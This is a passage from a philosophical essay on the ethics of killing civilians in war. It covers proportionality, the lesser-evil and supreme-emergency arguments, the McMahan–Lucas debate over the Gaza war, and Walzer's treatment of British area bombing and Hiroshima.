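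Hurka replies that an invasion threatens the rights of millions of people for many years. The invader also threatens to kill anyone who resists, and intrudes on a country its citizens regard as a kind of home. Hurka thinks these facts together justify killing, though he doesn't claim that any one of them would by itself. To show that the threat to kill matters, he imagines a thief who demands a dollar and will kill you if you refuse. You may not kill him to keep the dollar, but you may perhaps break his arm, which would be too much if he had made no threat.

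This is a convincing defence of a large democracy that faces conquest, but it is much less helpful for deciding how many deaths would be too many, or whether to fight for a small territory with few inhabitants. Hurka admits this. He finds no deeper value that self-government and human life share, so people can't compare them by asking how much of it each contains and must rely on direct moral judgement. He denies that this makes the test useless, because some cases are clear. An army that kills many enemy civilians to avoid losing a few soldiers acts disproportionately, even if nobody can say exactly how many deaths it takes to make its attacks wrong.

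Brandt avoided the difficulty by assuming that a government could put a value on victory, but the proportionality test cannot supply that figure.

Commanders face the same problem in single attacks, where they have to compare "unlike quantities and values", according to a war crimes tribunal's report quoted by Gisel. Suppose bombing a bridge would delay an enemy division by two days and kill 12 civilians. An officer could estimate how many soldiers' lives the delay would save, but its main purpose may be to stop the enemy from taking a city. Two honest officers with the same information might disagree about whether that is worth 12 deaths. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol, the interests of civilians should prevail when there is reason to hesitate. An officer who is unsure should therefore not bomb the bridge, but an officer who values the city highly enough may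 have no doubts, and the advice would then not apply.

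## Whether proportionality can justify killing innocent bystanders

The proportionality test limits how many civilians an army may knowingly kill as a side effect, so it takes for granted that the army may kill some. Charles Trumbull, an American law professor and former State Department lawyer, rejects that assumption. Trumbull (2023), in *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War*, argues roughly as follows:

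1. Only self-defence, which includes defending others, can justify killing people in war.
2. Everyone has a right to life, and self-defence justifies killing only people who have lost that right by doing something morally relevant, such as posing an unjust threat.
3. Many civilians have done nothing of the kind.
4. Therefore nobody may knowingly kill those civilians, even in a lawful war of self-defence.

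Philosophers disagree about the details of premise 2. Suppose someone has pushed a man off a tall building, and the man will crush you unless you vaporise him with a laser gun. Michael Otsuka thinks you may not, because the man has done nothing and is no more to blame than a falling rock. Judith Thomson thinks you may, because he will otherwise violate your right to life. But neither would let you kill a bystander to save yourself, for example by diverting a runaway trolley that is heading for you onto a track where it will kill someone else.

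Trumbull thinks that a child asleep next to an arms depot is in the same position as the person on the other track in the trolley problem. The law treats five such children the same as five munitions workers, though the workers may have lost some of their moral protection by making weapons for an unjust war.

Trumbull argues that the doctrine of double effect focuses on the wrong person. A pilot who bombs a depot may sincerely not intend a child's death, but the pilot's intentions are not something the child did, so they cannot take away the child's right to live. Trumbull also doubts that intending a death is morally different from acting while knowing it will happen.

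### The lesser-evil reply

The usual reply is that premise 1 is false because killing people who keep their right to life can still be justified as the lesser evil. McMahan (2024), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel’s Invasion of Gaza, 2023–2024*, describes this as the standard justification for harming an innocent person, and applies it to the case of a runaway trolley, which most people would divert away from five people and towards one.

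Trumbull admits in a footnote that this case is in some tension with his view. He cites Thomson's explanation that whoever diverts the trolley only moves an existing danger from more people to fewer, which is not true of an air force that drops bombs.

Another of Trumbull's examples is closer to bombing. He thinks a driver may not run over a bystander to reach a family trapped in a burning vehicle, however many people the driver could save, because killing is worse than letting die. I don't think that reason shows that the number is irrelevant. If killing is worse by some limited amount, saving enough people could still outweigh it. Suppose the driver is carrying the only antidote to a poison in a town's water, and 10,000 people will die if she stops for the bystander. An absolutist would tell her to stop, but many people who agree with Trumbull about the family would not.

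The lesser-evil reply allows much less killing than the law does. If an army must save five innocent people for each one it kills, it may shell the garrison's ammunition store at noon, killing 30 people, only if doing so saves at least 150. Trumbull's view is stricter still, and an army could hardly fight near a city without violating it.

In the Lieber Institute's *Collateral Damage and Innocent Bystanders in War* (2023), which summarises his argument, he warns against changing the law to ban all attacks that foreseeably kill innocent civilians. Soldiers cannot tell which residents have contributed to the war, let alone how much. Armies would also ignore a total ban, or start to classify more people as combatants. He sees the present law as a compromise. The principle of discrimination protects some civilians, such as a minister who planned an unjust war, more than morality requires, while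 proportionality protects innocent civilians less than it should. He calls proportionality a "release valve" that helps keep the legal definition of a civilian broad.

Trumbull wants states to admit that a lawful attack may still be immoral, and to take extra precautions. His article begins with the United States, which by the Defense Department's count killed at least 132 civilians in 2019 in countries with which it was not at war.

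### Attacks by the side in the wrong

Trumbull considers only states that are lawfully defending themselves. An aggressor has a further problem, which McMahan raised in 1994.

Suppose the commander at the siege is an invader. Destroying the ammunition store would help the invaders capture the city. Since a military gain is only as good as what it leads to, this counts as another harm, not a benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that no innocent deaths would have been proportionate to Iraq's capturing Kuwaiti territory and oil.

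There are exceptions, because soldiers fighting an unjust war can still do some good. For example, the invader's troops might destroy a battery that is about to shell civilians in the invading country. According to the encyclopedia, protecting comrades and compatriots can sometimes make side-effect deaths proportionate, and a war can have both just and unjust phases. But the attack fails the necessity test if the invader could have protected those civilians just as well by withdrawing.

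The legal test of proportionality is the same for both sides, so an invader can pass it. Dill and Shue defend rules that ignore which side is in the right. Their reason applies here too, because nearly every army would claim any permission meant only for the just side. States have also found it very hard to agree on what counts as a just cause.

Neutral rules can improve the conduct of an army that should not be fighting at all. The actual law gives the invader a reason to shell the store at midnight, when two people would die, rather than at noon, when 30 would. A law that only forbade every attack by the invader would give no reason to choose the less deadly time.

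Even so, the invader may still be acting wrongly. Yitzhak Benbaji argues that soldiers on both sides tacitly waive their right not to be attacked by each other, because every state benefits from having a disciplined army. According to the encyclopedia, this could at most justify killing soldiers, since the people who live beside the store have not waived their rights. The encyclopedia also distinguishes what someone ought to do from which laws would work best for people who often do wrong. McMahan's argument concerns what the invader ought to do, so someone can accept it and still support a neutral law.

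### Civilians whom the enemy hides behind

An army that keeps rockets under a hospital deliberately puts the patients in danger. Some people conclude that an attacker may give those patients' lives less weight than other civilians' lives. The encyclopedia's example is an assault by Syrian rebels on Raqqa when the Islamic State held the city and operated from residential areas.

One argument for the discount is that defenders who choose to fight from among civilians are to blame when those civilians die. Another is that if hiding behind civilians prevents attacks, more armies will do it, so ignoring the tactic may protect civilians in the long run.

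Lazar replies in the encyclopedia that people should lose their rights only through what they do themselves. The patients did not choose to have rockets under their beds, unlike people who volunteer to stand in front of a target. McMahan adds that shooting through an innocent person to stop a murderer who is using them as a shield is no easier to justify than killing a bystander as a side effect, and may be harder. The shooter is no less responsible because the murderer is also to blame.

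Lazar also finds the deterrence argument oddly circular, because we would be abandoning our moral restraint to punish people for exploiting it. Suppose destroying a rocket store would save 20 people and kill 30 whom the enemy is using as shields. Someone who gives all lives equal weight will call this disproportionate. If each shield's life counts for half, the 30 deaths weigh the same as 15, and the attack counts as proportionate. Yet the 30 did nothing to warrant the lower weight, and the attack still kills more people than it saves. If the attacker justifies their deaths as a way to discourage other armies from using shields, then he is using those deaths as a means, which makes them harder to justify.

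Rule-consequentialists could still accept the discount if it saved enough people over many wars, but whether it would depends on why the enemy hides behind civilians. An army that does so to avoid attack has less reason to if the attack will come anyway, while one that wants pictures of dead civilians to win sympathy abroad has more.

### The dispute over Gaza

These questions all arose in the debate about Israel's war in Gaza. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel. By the figures McMahan uses, the attackers killed 695 Israeli civilians, 373 members of the security forces and 71 foreigners. They also took 251 hostages. Israel responded by bombing and invading Gaza.

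Michael Walzer called proportionality "a fool's game". He argued that casualty figures are always disputed, and that people can weigh them against anything from the value of one rocket launcher to the safety of a country. McMahan answers with a case in which someone can prevent a murder only by throwing a grenade into a crowd, and the grenade kills 100 bystanders. She did not intend their deaths and took the only precaution available, so McMahan thinks only proportionality can explain why she acted wrongly.

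McMahan calls Hamas's war unjust and accepts that Israel had a right to defend its citizens, but he argues that Israel's war was disproportionate even on assumptions he considers highly favourable to Israel.

McMahan first needs a ratio of deaths to lives saved. A lesser-evil justification would require Israel to save about five people for each innocent person it killed. To test whether shared citizenship changes this ratio much, he imagines an American soldier in occupied Germany after the Second World War who can save an American girl from a murderer only by also killing two German girls. He cannot believe this would be permissible. But he assumes, for the sake of argument, that Israel may kill five Gazan civilians for each Israeli civilian it saves, which is 25 times as many as the lesser-evil ratio allows.

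The number of lives an attack must save depends greatly on the ratio chosen. McMahan cites two Israeli intelligence officers who said the army decided early in the war that it could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior Hamas operative it targeted. An attack that killed 20 civilians would have to save 100 Israelis under the lesser-evil ratio, but only four under the permissive ratio.

McMahan then estimates how many civilians died. At the end of February 2024, Gaza's Health Ministry put the dead at about 30,000, and the Israeli army said it had killed more than 13,000 militants. These figures imply that 57% of the dead were civilians. By 7 October 2024 the total had reached about 42,000, so the same percentage gives 24,000 civilians. At a ratio of five civilians killed to one saved, the war had to save 24,000 / 5 = 4,800 Israeli civilians to be proportionate.

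He believes the true number of civilian deaths was higher. If militants also made up 43% of the wounded, Hamas would have suffered 59,000 casualties in a force of about 40,000.

McMahan considers it negligibly likely that Hamas would have killed anywhere near 4,800 civilians. Hamas had killed 27 Israeli civilians in four short wars between 2008 and 2021. He also lists nine things Israel could have done instead of invading, including strengthening the border barrier, stationing more troops along it, improving missile defence and working towards a Palestinian state. He thinks even some of these would have protected Israelis better than the war did, so he calls the war unnecessary as well.

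McMahan applies the same permissive ratio to the rescue of four hostages from the Nuseirat refugee camp in June 2024. The Health Ministry said 274 Palestinians died, and the Israeli army said fewer than 100. He assumes that 150 civilians died, or about 37 for each hostage, and notes that the hostages might have survived without the raid.

Lucas (2025), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel's Invasion of Gaza*, objects that this calculation leaves out most of what states fight for. Lucas argues that if Israel had evacuated everyone near the border and Hamas had only occupied some of the land, Israel would still have been justified in fighting to get it back, even if some innocent Gazans died. Lucas also counts long-term security and deterrence among the aims that matter. McMahan had argued that using the destruction of Gaza to frighten Hezbollah, an armed group in Lebanon, or its backer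 Iran would be terrorism. Lucas replies that Israel restored deterrence through precise strikes on enemy leaders, which killed few or no civilians.

In *Israel's War Against Gazans*, McMahan (2025) agrees that other goods count, but says other harms must then count too. By October 2025 these included severe wounds to about 170,000 people, malnutrition, and the loss of homes. He thinks Hamas could not have threatened Israel's sovereignty, and that deterrence may last only until Israel has a different government. He adds that if defending a state can justify so many deaths, Palestinians could make a similar argument for creating one.

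Whether the war was proportionate depends partly on facts, such as how much and for how long it deterred Israel's enemies, and whether Hamas could have held Israeli territory. It also depends on moral questions, such as how many civilian deaths the territory would be worth, and whether deterrence counts in a war's favour when it comes from fear of what happened to civilians.

Lucas's argument about partiality is almost entirely moral. He says protecting its own people is a central purpose of any state. In 2011 Israel released 1,027 prisoners in exchange for one captured soldier, Gilad Shalit. Lucas thinks Hamas can hardly object when Israel gives its own citizens priority in war, since Hamas exploits the value Israel puts on them. He does not say how many deaths this priority could justify.

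McMahan answers that it doesn't matter whether Hamas can object, because the innocent people Israel harms can. He adds that if a nation may use all available means to bring its people home, as Lucas suggests in describing Israeli policy, then Palestinians could use any means to free innocent Palestinians from Israeli prisons.

Lucas's third objection is that McMahan, in assessing liability, focuses too narrowly on whether Gazans voted for Hamas. Some civilians helped hold hostages, and others applauded the killings. Lucas quotes the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, who argues that people who cheer the slaughter of innocents weaken their standing to complain if the other side gives their lives less weight. Lucas accepts that this does not by itself justify harming them, but thinks it makes the harm easier to justify. He also sees war as a conflict between collectives, whose members share in the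 consequences of their leaders' choices.

McMahan agrees that civilians can become liable, even to lethal attack, if they would otherwise contribute significantly to an unjust war. He denies that many Gazans met this condition. Almost half of them were children, and 67% of respondents in a poll taken just before the attack said they had little or no trust in the Hamas authorities. He says those who cheered were a handful in a population of more than two million, and that a child cannot lose protection because of what other members of a national group have done.

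Evidence could show how many Gazans helped Hamas, but not whether cheering makes someone's death count for less. Discounting such deaths would also have a limited effect on McMahan's calculation. At least 16,000 of the 42,000 dead were thought to be children. If all of them were civilians and every adult were left out, the war would have had to save 3,200 Israelis instead of 4,800.

The two also disagree about what would have happened without the war. Lucas says that McMahan's alternatives rely on hindsight, and that Israel's enemies might have taken them as signs of weakness and attacked again. McMahan replies that nobody can judge proportionality without comparing the war with what would have happened otherwise, and that Lucas makes such comparisons himself when he discusses deterrence. The disagreement is factual, although nobody can observe the answer. It continues in a later exchange,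 in which McMahan (2026), in *Peace in Gaza*, disputes Quassim Cassam's claim that Israel's only viable strategy was to fight until it had "crushed" Hamas.

Either kind of disagreement can change the verdict. Suppose the war prevented one more attack like that of 7 October, which killed 766 civilians, including foreigners. With 24,000 civilian deaths, the war would be proportionate only if it were permissible to kill more than 31 Gazan civilians for each person saved. If the war prevented seven such attacks, a ratio of five to one would be enough. At that ratio, McMahan's later estimate that the war had killed at least 50,000 innocent people by October 2025 would raise the number it had to save from 4,800 to 10,000.

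### Exempting whole wars from the test

*The Limited Reach of Ad Bellum Proportionality* (2025), by Daniel Statman, argues that states fighting defensive wars should not have to judge whether the war as a whole is proportionate. On the common view, morality forbids a state to fight an otherwise justified war that it expects to be disproportionate, but the law does not. Statman thinks the reasons against a legal ban apply equally to a moral one: states would ignore it, and if they did obey it, aggressors would be much harder to deter. He also thinks no one can establish in advance whether a war will be disproportionate. He concludes that all states would benefit from agreeing to exempt one another from the requirement.

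Suppose a state seizes a neighbour's province of 5,000 people and plans to harm only those who resist. The victim can recover the province only by making 1,000 attacks on military targets, each of which will kill 20 enemy civilians. Each attack might pass the legal test, because it destroys something of real military value. Together they would kill 20,000 civilians, four times the province's population. Under the test for the whole war, the victim might have to give up the province, but under Statman's exemption it could fight. It would still have to obey the rule of discrimination and judge the proportionality of each attack. Limiting the exemption to defensive wars might restrain governments less than it seems to, since both sides usually say they are defending themselves.

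The argument that states would ignore a moral rule is weak, because people often ignore rules they ought to follow. The argument about deterrence is stronger. If everyone knows that a state will surrender rather than kill too many enemy civilians, an aggressor can defeat it by basing an army among those civilians. But this supports the exemption only if the exemption prevents enough wars to make up for the deaths it permits. The difficulty of predicting deaths matters most in close cases. In the example of the province, a government could be wrong by several thousand deaths and still know that the war would kill far more people than live there.

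It is also unclear why an agreement between states should bind the civilians who would die because of it. They might accept the exemption if it made them safer overall, but people ruled by an aggressive dictator could reasonably refuse. The agreement also does not easily extend to wars against armed groups such as Hamas, which are not parties to it. In his reply to Statman, quoted by Lucas, McMahan imagines someone who can stop a culpable attacker only by killing 50 children as a side effect. If that person may not do it, Statman has to explain how governments could permit one another to do the same on a larger scale. Lucas objects that such cases leave out whatever makes war different from individual self-defence.

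Some lawyers argue that the law does contain such a limit. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Jus ad Bellum and LOAC Obligations* describes necessity and proportionality as core legal preconditions for using force in self-defence, though it asks whether they still govern a state's operations once an armed conflict is under way. Ulbricht and Weiner (2026), in *There Is Nothing Left*, use satellite radar images of the damage to apply the legal requirement to Gaza as a whole, and conclude that Israel violated it. If they are right about the law, states have not exempted one another from the requirement, and Statman's agreement would have to change the existing rules.

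## Exceptions for extreme emergencies

Even Statman's exemption for defensive wars would not let a state aim at civilians. Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, allows this in what he calls a supreme emergency, a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. He normally holds that a country must respect civilians' rights even if it loses the war as a result. But he thinks a government may deliberately kill innocent people if nothing else will prevent a defeat that would lead to the massacre or enslavement of a whole people.

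### A danger both close and terrible

Walzer's exception requires a danger that is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. A general who will lose a border province next week faces an imminent danger, but not one of that kind. A government's fear that a hostile dictator may have a plague weapon in ten years fails the test only because the danger is not imminent.

Walzer insists on the second condition because leaders like to argue from the first alone. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that a man with his back to the wall would use any weapon he had, whatever he had promised. Walzer replies that people at war say their backs are to the wall whenever they expect to lose, though defeat may mean only giving up some territory or paying an indemnity. He also denies that individuals always save themselves at innocent people's expense, since we often tell people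 they have a duty to accept a risk, and some do.

Walzer's standard for the second condition is Nazism, which he calls "an ultimate threat to everything decent in our lives". He adds, with some hesitation, that a threat to enslave or exterminate a single nation would be enough. Hardly anyone thinks a person may kill bystanders to save his own life, so Walzer has to explain why a nation may. He doubts that numbers explain it, since a large nation would then have rights that a small one lacked. He relies instead on the value of a community whose members share a way of life and pass it on to their children.

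### British bombing from 1940 to 1945

Britain abandoned its limits on bombing in stages. In June 1940 the air force ordered its crews to identify and aim at particular targets, and forbade indiscriminate bombing. After the German raid on Coventry in November, it told them to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 it was telling them to aim at built-up areas, not at dockyards or aircraft factories. That year Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, calculated that bombing working-class districts could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943. The whole campaign killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000.

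Part of the reason was technical. British bombers could fly effectively only at night, and their crews could not reliably find anything smaller than a fairly large city. A 1941 study found that about two thirds of the aircraft attacked their target, and that only a third of those, or about two in nine of all the aircraft, dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Walzer thinks it would have been dishonest for such a force to say that it was aiming at a factory and that the ruined streets were a side effect, since the crews could expect to miss the factory and hit the streets.

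Walzer believes that Britain faced a supreme emergency from the fall of France in 1940 until the summer of 1942. Hitler's armies were winning everywhere, and Britain could attack Germany only with Bomber Command. Churchill claimed in September 1940 that the bombers alone provided "the means of victory". Walzer says nobody had a right to be so certain. But if giving up the raids would have made Germany's eventual defeat much less likely, he thinks the government had to commit the certain crime of killing innocent people for a chance to prevent the immeasurable evil of a Nazi triumph. It also had to take the best advice available and look for other ways to avoid defeat.

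Revenge was no justification, and Walzer doubts that the public needed revenge. In a 1941 poll, about three quarters of people in some barely bombed rural areas of the north wanted reprisal raids, compared with 45% in central London.

In July 1942 Churchill said that the Soviet and American war efforts had opened up other ways to win. Walzer argues that the bombing of cities should have stopped then. Instead it grew heavier, and most of the German civilians it killed died after the emergency was over. In February 1945, with the war almost won, the Allies burned Dresden. Walzer put the dead at about 100,000, but a commission of historians concluded in 2010 that no more than 25,000 had died. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, argued that the later raids would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer answers that civilians' rights rule out this calculation once disaster no longer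 threatens.

Walzer's dates can be disputed. The Soviet Union had been fighting Germany since June 1941 and the United States since December. Anyone who thinks the emergency ended when Britain gained those allies must condemn the policy of aiming at homes from the moment it became explicit.

Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, denies that Britain ever had to choose between bombing cities and defeat. He argues that the air force had chosen to bomb cities long before 1940. Its first chief, Hugh Trenchard, said in the 1920s that the army's policy was to defeat the enemy army and "ours is to defeat the enemy nation". In the 1930s another officer, John Slessor, taught that aircraft should support troops and attack supply lines instead, and the Americans did this to great effect before the Normandy landings. Bellamy also notes that German production in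 July 1944 was more than three times what it had been in February 1942, though it might have grown even faster without the bombing.

This history supports Anscombe's warning about leaders who plead necessity after their own blunders. It is less useful for judging what Churchill should have done in November 1940, when he could use only the aircraft Britain already had. But even then he could have heeded the repeated calls, which Walzer records, to use the bombers in support of the army and put off the attack on Germany until it was more likely to succeed. So Walzer's defence of the early raids depends on the belief that waiting would have made a Nazi victory much more likely.

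### Why Hiroshima fails the test

American leaders thought that invading Japan would cause up to a million more American casualties and even more Japanese ones. Walzer accepts that millions of deaths would be a great evil, and that extreme measures might be justified to prevent it. But he points out that the United States itself was threatening to cause those deaths. Britain argued in 1940 that it had to bomb cities to stop the Nazis from conquering and slaughtering people, whereas the American argument in 1945 was that the United States would go on burning cities, and then invade, unless it used the atomic bomb.

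Like Anscombe, Walzer blames the demand for unconditional surrender. He thinks Japan's rulers were engaged in a "more ordinary sort of military expansion", so they needed to be defeated but not overthrown. In his view, the Americans owed the Japanese people an attempt at negotiation, and bombing Hiroshima without making one was a double crime.

Nathanson objects to the contrast with Nazism, as Primoratz reports in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* (2011). Japanese atrocities were also systematic and on a huge scale, and a detailed account of them provokes much the same horror. This is a good objection to the word "ordinary", but it does not justify using the bomb. By August 1945 Japan had no chance of winning, so the danger that it would rule Asia was no longer imminent, however terrible its rule had been.

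### The ten-thousandth person

Walzer's exception is an example of threshold deontology, the view that prohibitions no longer hold once enough is at stake. Nagel defends absolutism but qualifies it in a similar way. He thinks it is certainly right to keep the prohibitions unless the case for breaking them is "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain".

It is hard to say where the threshold lies. Suppose that killing one innocent person becomes permissible when it would save 10,000 others. A commander must then let 9,999 people die, but may kill the innocent person if one more person wanders into danger. The victim has the same rights in both cases, and the newcomer's life is worth no more than anyone else's. The commander even has a reason to lure a 10,000th person into danger, because the killing would then be permissible and would save all 10,000.

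One reply is that the threshold is vague, like the threshold for baldness. Some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't, though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Saving two people may likewise be clearly too little to justify killing an innocent person, and saving ten million clearly enough, without an exact number at which the answer changes. A vague threshold avoids the absurd precision, but a commander with 9,999 people in danger still has to decide whether that is enough.

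A better reply is that the reason against killing keeps its full weight on both sides of the threshold. Each person in danger adds a little to the case for killing, until one more person makes that case the stronger one. Act-consequentialists have thresholds too, since they think killing 1,000 people to save 999 is wrong but killing them to save 1,001 is right. Near a threshold the two options are almost equally bad, so it isn't surprising that a small change can reverse the verdict. Since the reason against killing is outweighed but not cancelled, the victim still has a complaint, and luring someone into danger is a further wrong that the commander has to count.

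Schwenkenbecher (2009), in *Terrorism, Supreme Emergency and Killing the Innocent*, recommends this kind of view to Walzer. Walzer describes his own position as a "utilitarianism of extremity", in which rights hold firm until disaster is close and then calculation takes over. If calculation took over once 10,000 lives were at stake, a commander could kill 9,999 innocent people to save 10,000, though he could not kill even one to save 9,999. If the reason against each killing keeps its weight, he must save 20,000 people to justify killing two.

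This makes the threshold a sliding scale that rises with the seriousness of the wrong. It takes far less to justify punching someone than to justify killing them. (Walzer uses "sliding scale" to mean that an army may break more rules the more just its cause is, an idea he rejects.) A sliding scale can be very strict. If 10,000 people must be saved for each person killed, killing 300,000 Germans would have been permissible only if it saved 3 billion people, more than the world's population in 1940. At 100 to one, it would have had to save 30 million.

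Bellamy objects that Walzer's exception is utilitarian and contradicts the theory of rights in the rest of Walzer's book. *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund, 2011) defends the exception as narrow and consistent with Walzer's belief that there is more than one source of moral value. More generally, a threshold deontologist, unlike a consequentialist, would still refuse to commit one murder to prevent two, so a critic would be wrong to say that a ban that can be outweighed is just consequentialism that counts killing as especially bad.

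No one has a convincing way to show that the ratio should be 100 and not 10,000. Some deontologists could avoid the question by denying that deaths add up, since nobody suffers all of them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if deaths don't add up, five deaths are no worse than one, and there is no reason to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Most people would find that harder to accept than a threshold they cannot locate exactly.

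### Testing the exception on one case

Suppose 40,000 people live in a valley and have no state of their own. The army of the surrounding country has orders to kill them all and will arrive within a week. The valley's militia can't stop it, and no other country will help. But the militia has captured a few missiles, which could burn down a residential district in the capital and kill about 2,000 civilians. The militia's leaders have good evidence that the government would then call off the army.

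The danger is close and terrible enough for Walzer, but he originally discussed the exception only for states. According to Primoratz, Walzer later conceded, in a remark added to an essay on terrorism, that stateless groups facing genocide might also be justified. Coady had asked why states should have this licence when other groups do not. If a community's survival is what matters, the valley has as good a claim as Britain. But Coady worries that large corporations and desperate individuals could then claim the exception too, until it was no longer rare. He would rather abolish it, so on his view the militia may not fire and Britain should not have bombed.

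Coady is right that the valley and Britain deserve the same treatment, but that doesn't mean both should be denied the exception. When a corporation collapses, its employees lose their jobs but not their lives, which is a good reason to deny the exception to corporations. Schwenkenbecher agrees with Coady about equal treatment but thinks that even terrorism against innocent people can be justified to prevent genocide or ethnic cleansing, if it is a last resort, proportionate and publicly declared.

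Nathanson, who defends civilian immunity because of its consequences, also rejects any exception. He fears that people will misuse an exception, because any frightening threat can feel like a supreme emergency. Many Americans would have said they faced one after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the attackers' supporters probably saw Western culture as an ultimate threat to everything decent in their own lives. Bellamy adds that Bosnian Serbs could have claimed a supreme emergency in the 1990s, however implausibly.

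In a genuine emergency like the valley, this caution would lead to more deaths. But if every genuine emergency were like that one, and every false alarm also led someone to kill 2,000 civilians, the exception would save lives overall only if more than one claim in twenty were genuine. That is far from certain, because governments readily describe their wars as struggles for survival. Still, Primoratz asks whether anyone could tell a people facing extermination that they must not save themselves because others would later abuse the precedent. The risk of abuse seems a poor reason to give them, even if it is a good reason to leave the exception out of a treaty.

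In an emergency, Bellamy would let the militia fight with fewer restrictions, but not aim at civilians. He would allow pilots to bomb from a safer height and soldiers to shoot without first checking for civilians. He would accept almost any number of unintended deaths if the military target were important enough. So the militia could destroy the army's headquarters in the middle of the district even if the attack killed the same 2,000 people, but it would have to spare the district if the headquarters were elsewhere.

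This preserves the rule against intended attacks, but it gives little protection to the people the rule is meant for. Suppose the headquarters stood in another district, where an attack would kill 6,000 people. Bellamy would permit that attack and forbid the one that killed 2,000. He admits he cannot prove that fewer civilians would die under his approach, but he expects so because it would rule out destroying whole cities and the cycles of revenge that follow. His claim that there are always better alternatives is unconvincing in the valley case, where the militia may have no military target that matters.

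Statman makes a different argument against the exception, which Benbaji (2010) explains in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*. Most people who accept the exception think it allows a small, decent community to save itself even by killing more people than it has members. If the only attack that would save the valley killed 80,000 civilians, the militia could not justify the attack as the lesser evil. Self-defence can justify killing more people than it saves, as when a person kills ten murderers to save one life, but this is because the murderers are responsible for the threat. A street cleaner in the capital is not responsible, and the city's children are even less so. Statman concludes that the exception has no moral basis.

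Benbaji tries to rescue it by arguing that killing people because one believes they have no moral worth is worse than ordinary murder, so preventing the extermination of a small people might justify killing even two million members of the nation that threatens it. But the militia's respect for the 80,000 people it kills would be little comfort to their families. Giving up the intuition that numbers don't matter seems more plausible. The militia could then justify killing 2,000 people to save 40,000 as the lesser evil, but not killing 80,000, so Statman's argument defeats only the broader permission.

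Primoratz accepts the exception but narrows it. He finds Walzer's descriptions of a supreme emergency too loose because they include both a threat to morality itself and a state's loss of independence. His own standard, which he calls "moral disaster", covers only the extermination of an entire people or its expulsion from its land, whether or not that people has a state. There must also be very strong reasons to believe that attacking civilians will work and that nothing else will. He does not think the bombing of German cities met this standard.

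The last requirement makes a large difference. If the missiles have probability *p* of stopping the army, they save an average of 40,000*p* people and kill 2,000. Someone who only counts lives would fire if *p* were above 5%. Someone who requires ten lives saved for each innocent person killed would need 50%. Neither Walzer nor Primoratz sets a figure. Under Walzer's wager, a truly immeasurable evil could seem to justify killing on a very slim chance, but Primoratz says that leaders without very strong evidence must hold back, even when desperate. Primoratz's requirement improves on Walzer's wager because the people in the capital have as much right to live as those in the valley.

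The other half of his standard, which covers expulsion, is harder to defend. Suppose the army planned to drive the valley's people into exile without killing anyone. Primoratz would still let them kill 2,000 civilians to prevent it. Yet he leaves out enslavement partly because an enslaved people can hope to be free again, and exiles can likewise hope to return. His focus on entire peoples is also awkward. It would permit killing civilians to save a people of 300, but not to save 40,000 members of a nation of ten million, even if an army was about to kill all 40,000.

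### Justified, excused or guilty?

If the militia's leader fires the missiles and saves the valley, it is still unclear how others should judge her.

Brian Orend, another critic whom Primoratz discusses, says that attacking civilians in a supreme emergency is wrong but may be excusable. He compares the nation to a man who grabs a bystander as a shield when someone tries to murder him. We would at first call him a coward, but we might forgive him if terror left him unable to do anything else. Primoratz replies that governments don't decide this way. Churchill and his advisers discussed the bombing in committees and compared it with other options, which they could not have done if they had been too terrified to think.

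The leader's excuse also does not cover anyone who helps her. Suppose she asks a general in a neighbouring country, who is in no danger, to fire the missiles for her. On Orend's view, the general has no excuse and must refuse. If the attack is justified as the lesser evil, the general may fire them. People who think the valley should be saved would probably want the general to agree, which suggests that they regard the attack as justified and not merely excused.

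Walzer believes that the leader does what she ought to do and is still guilty. In a 1973 essay on "dirty hands", which Primoratz quotes, he argued that nobody can govern successfully for long without sometimes doing wrong for the public good. He recognised that it seems paradoxical for someone to get dirty hands by doing what they ought to do. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, he answers that those who kill innocent people in a supreme emergency are murderers, "though in a good cause", and can prove their honour only by accepting responsibility for what they did.

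Nagel defends a similar thought. A man who becomes engaged to two people will wrong at least one of them, whatever he does. That does not trouble us much, because he caused the problem. But Nagel thinks the world, or someone else's crimes, might also leave a previously innocent person with no decent choice. This idea contradicts the common belief that people can always do what they ought to do, and Nagel admits that it is strongly counterintuitive. When someone has no choice but to do something terrible, he says, it still "does not become all right".

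On Nagel's view, the leader does wrong by firing and might also do wrong by letting 40,000 people die. Primoratz thinks this view confuses two situations. In a true dilemma, both options are equally wrong and nothing can settle which to choose. In most conflicts, one option is less wrong, so a person ought to choose it and regret the duty she had to break. The valley case looks like the second kind. If the leader ought to fire, it is hard to call her a murderer, but regret alone is not enough. She has wronged 2,000 people who kept their right to live, so she owes their families an honest account and whatever compensation she can give. The idea that a reason can be outweighed without being cancelled explains why she owes them this, without implying that every choice open to her was a crime.

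Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, argues that war always requires people to dirty their hands, and that a supreme emergency need not make them any dirtier. On the lesser-evil view he is partly right, because even a pilot who justifiably bombs an arms factory wrongs the innocent people who live beside it. Parkin calls supreme emergencies tragic, in reply to the argument that the duty to protect some innocent people can override the ban on killing others.

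Walzer doesn't want courts to punish leaders who kill in a genuine emergency, but he thinks their country should find some way to acknowledge the wrong. His example is Harris, although most of the raids Harris ordered came after the emergency had passed. After the war, the government did not give Harris a peerage, as it had other well-known commanders. Westminster Abbey put up a plaque naming the fighter pilots who had died, but none for the bomber crews, who had suffered far heavier losses. (Britain unveiled a memorial to them in London in 2012.) Walzer sees some value in the snub because it reaffirmed the rules, but he recognises that it was cruel to men who had followed orders. Churchill was at least as responsible, and he never admitted that the bombing was wrong. Walzer would have preferred him to praise the crews' courage and tell the country plainly what had been done to ensure its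 survival.

### What the International Court left open

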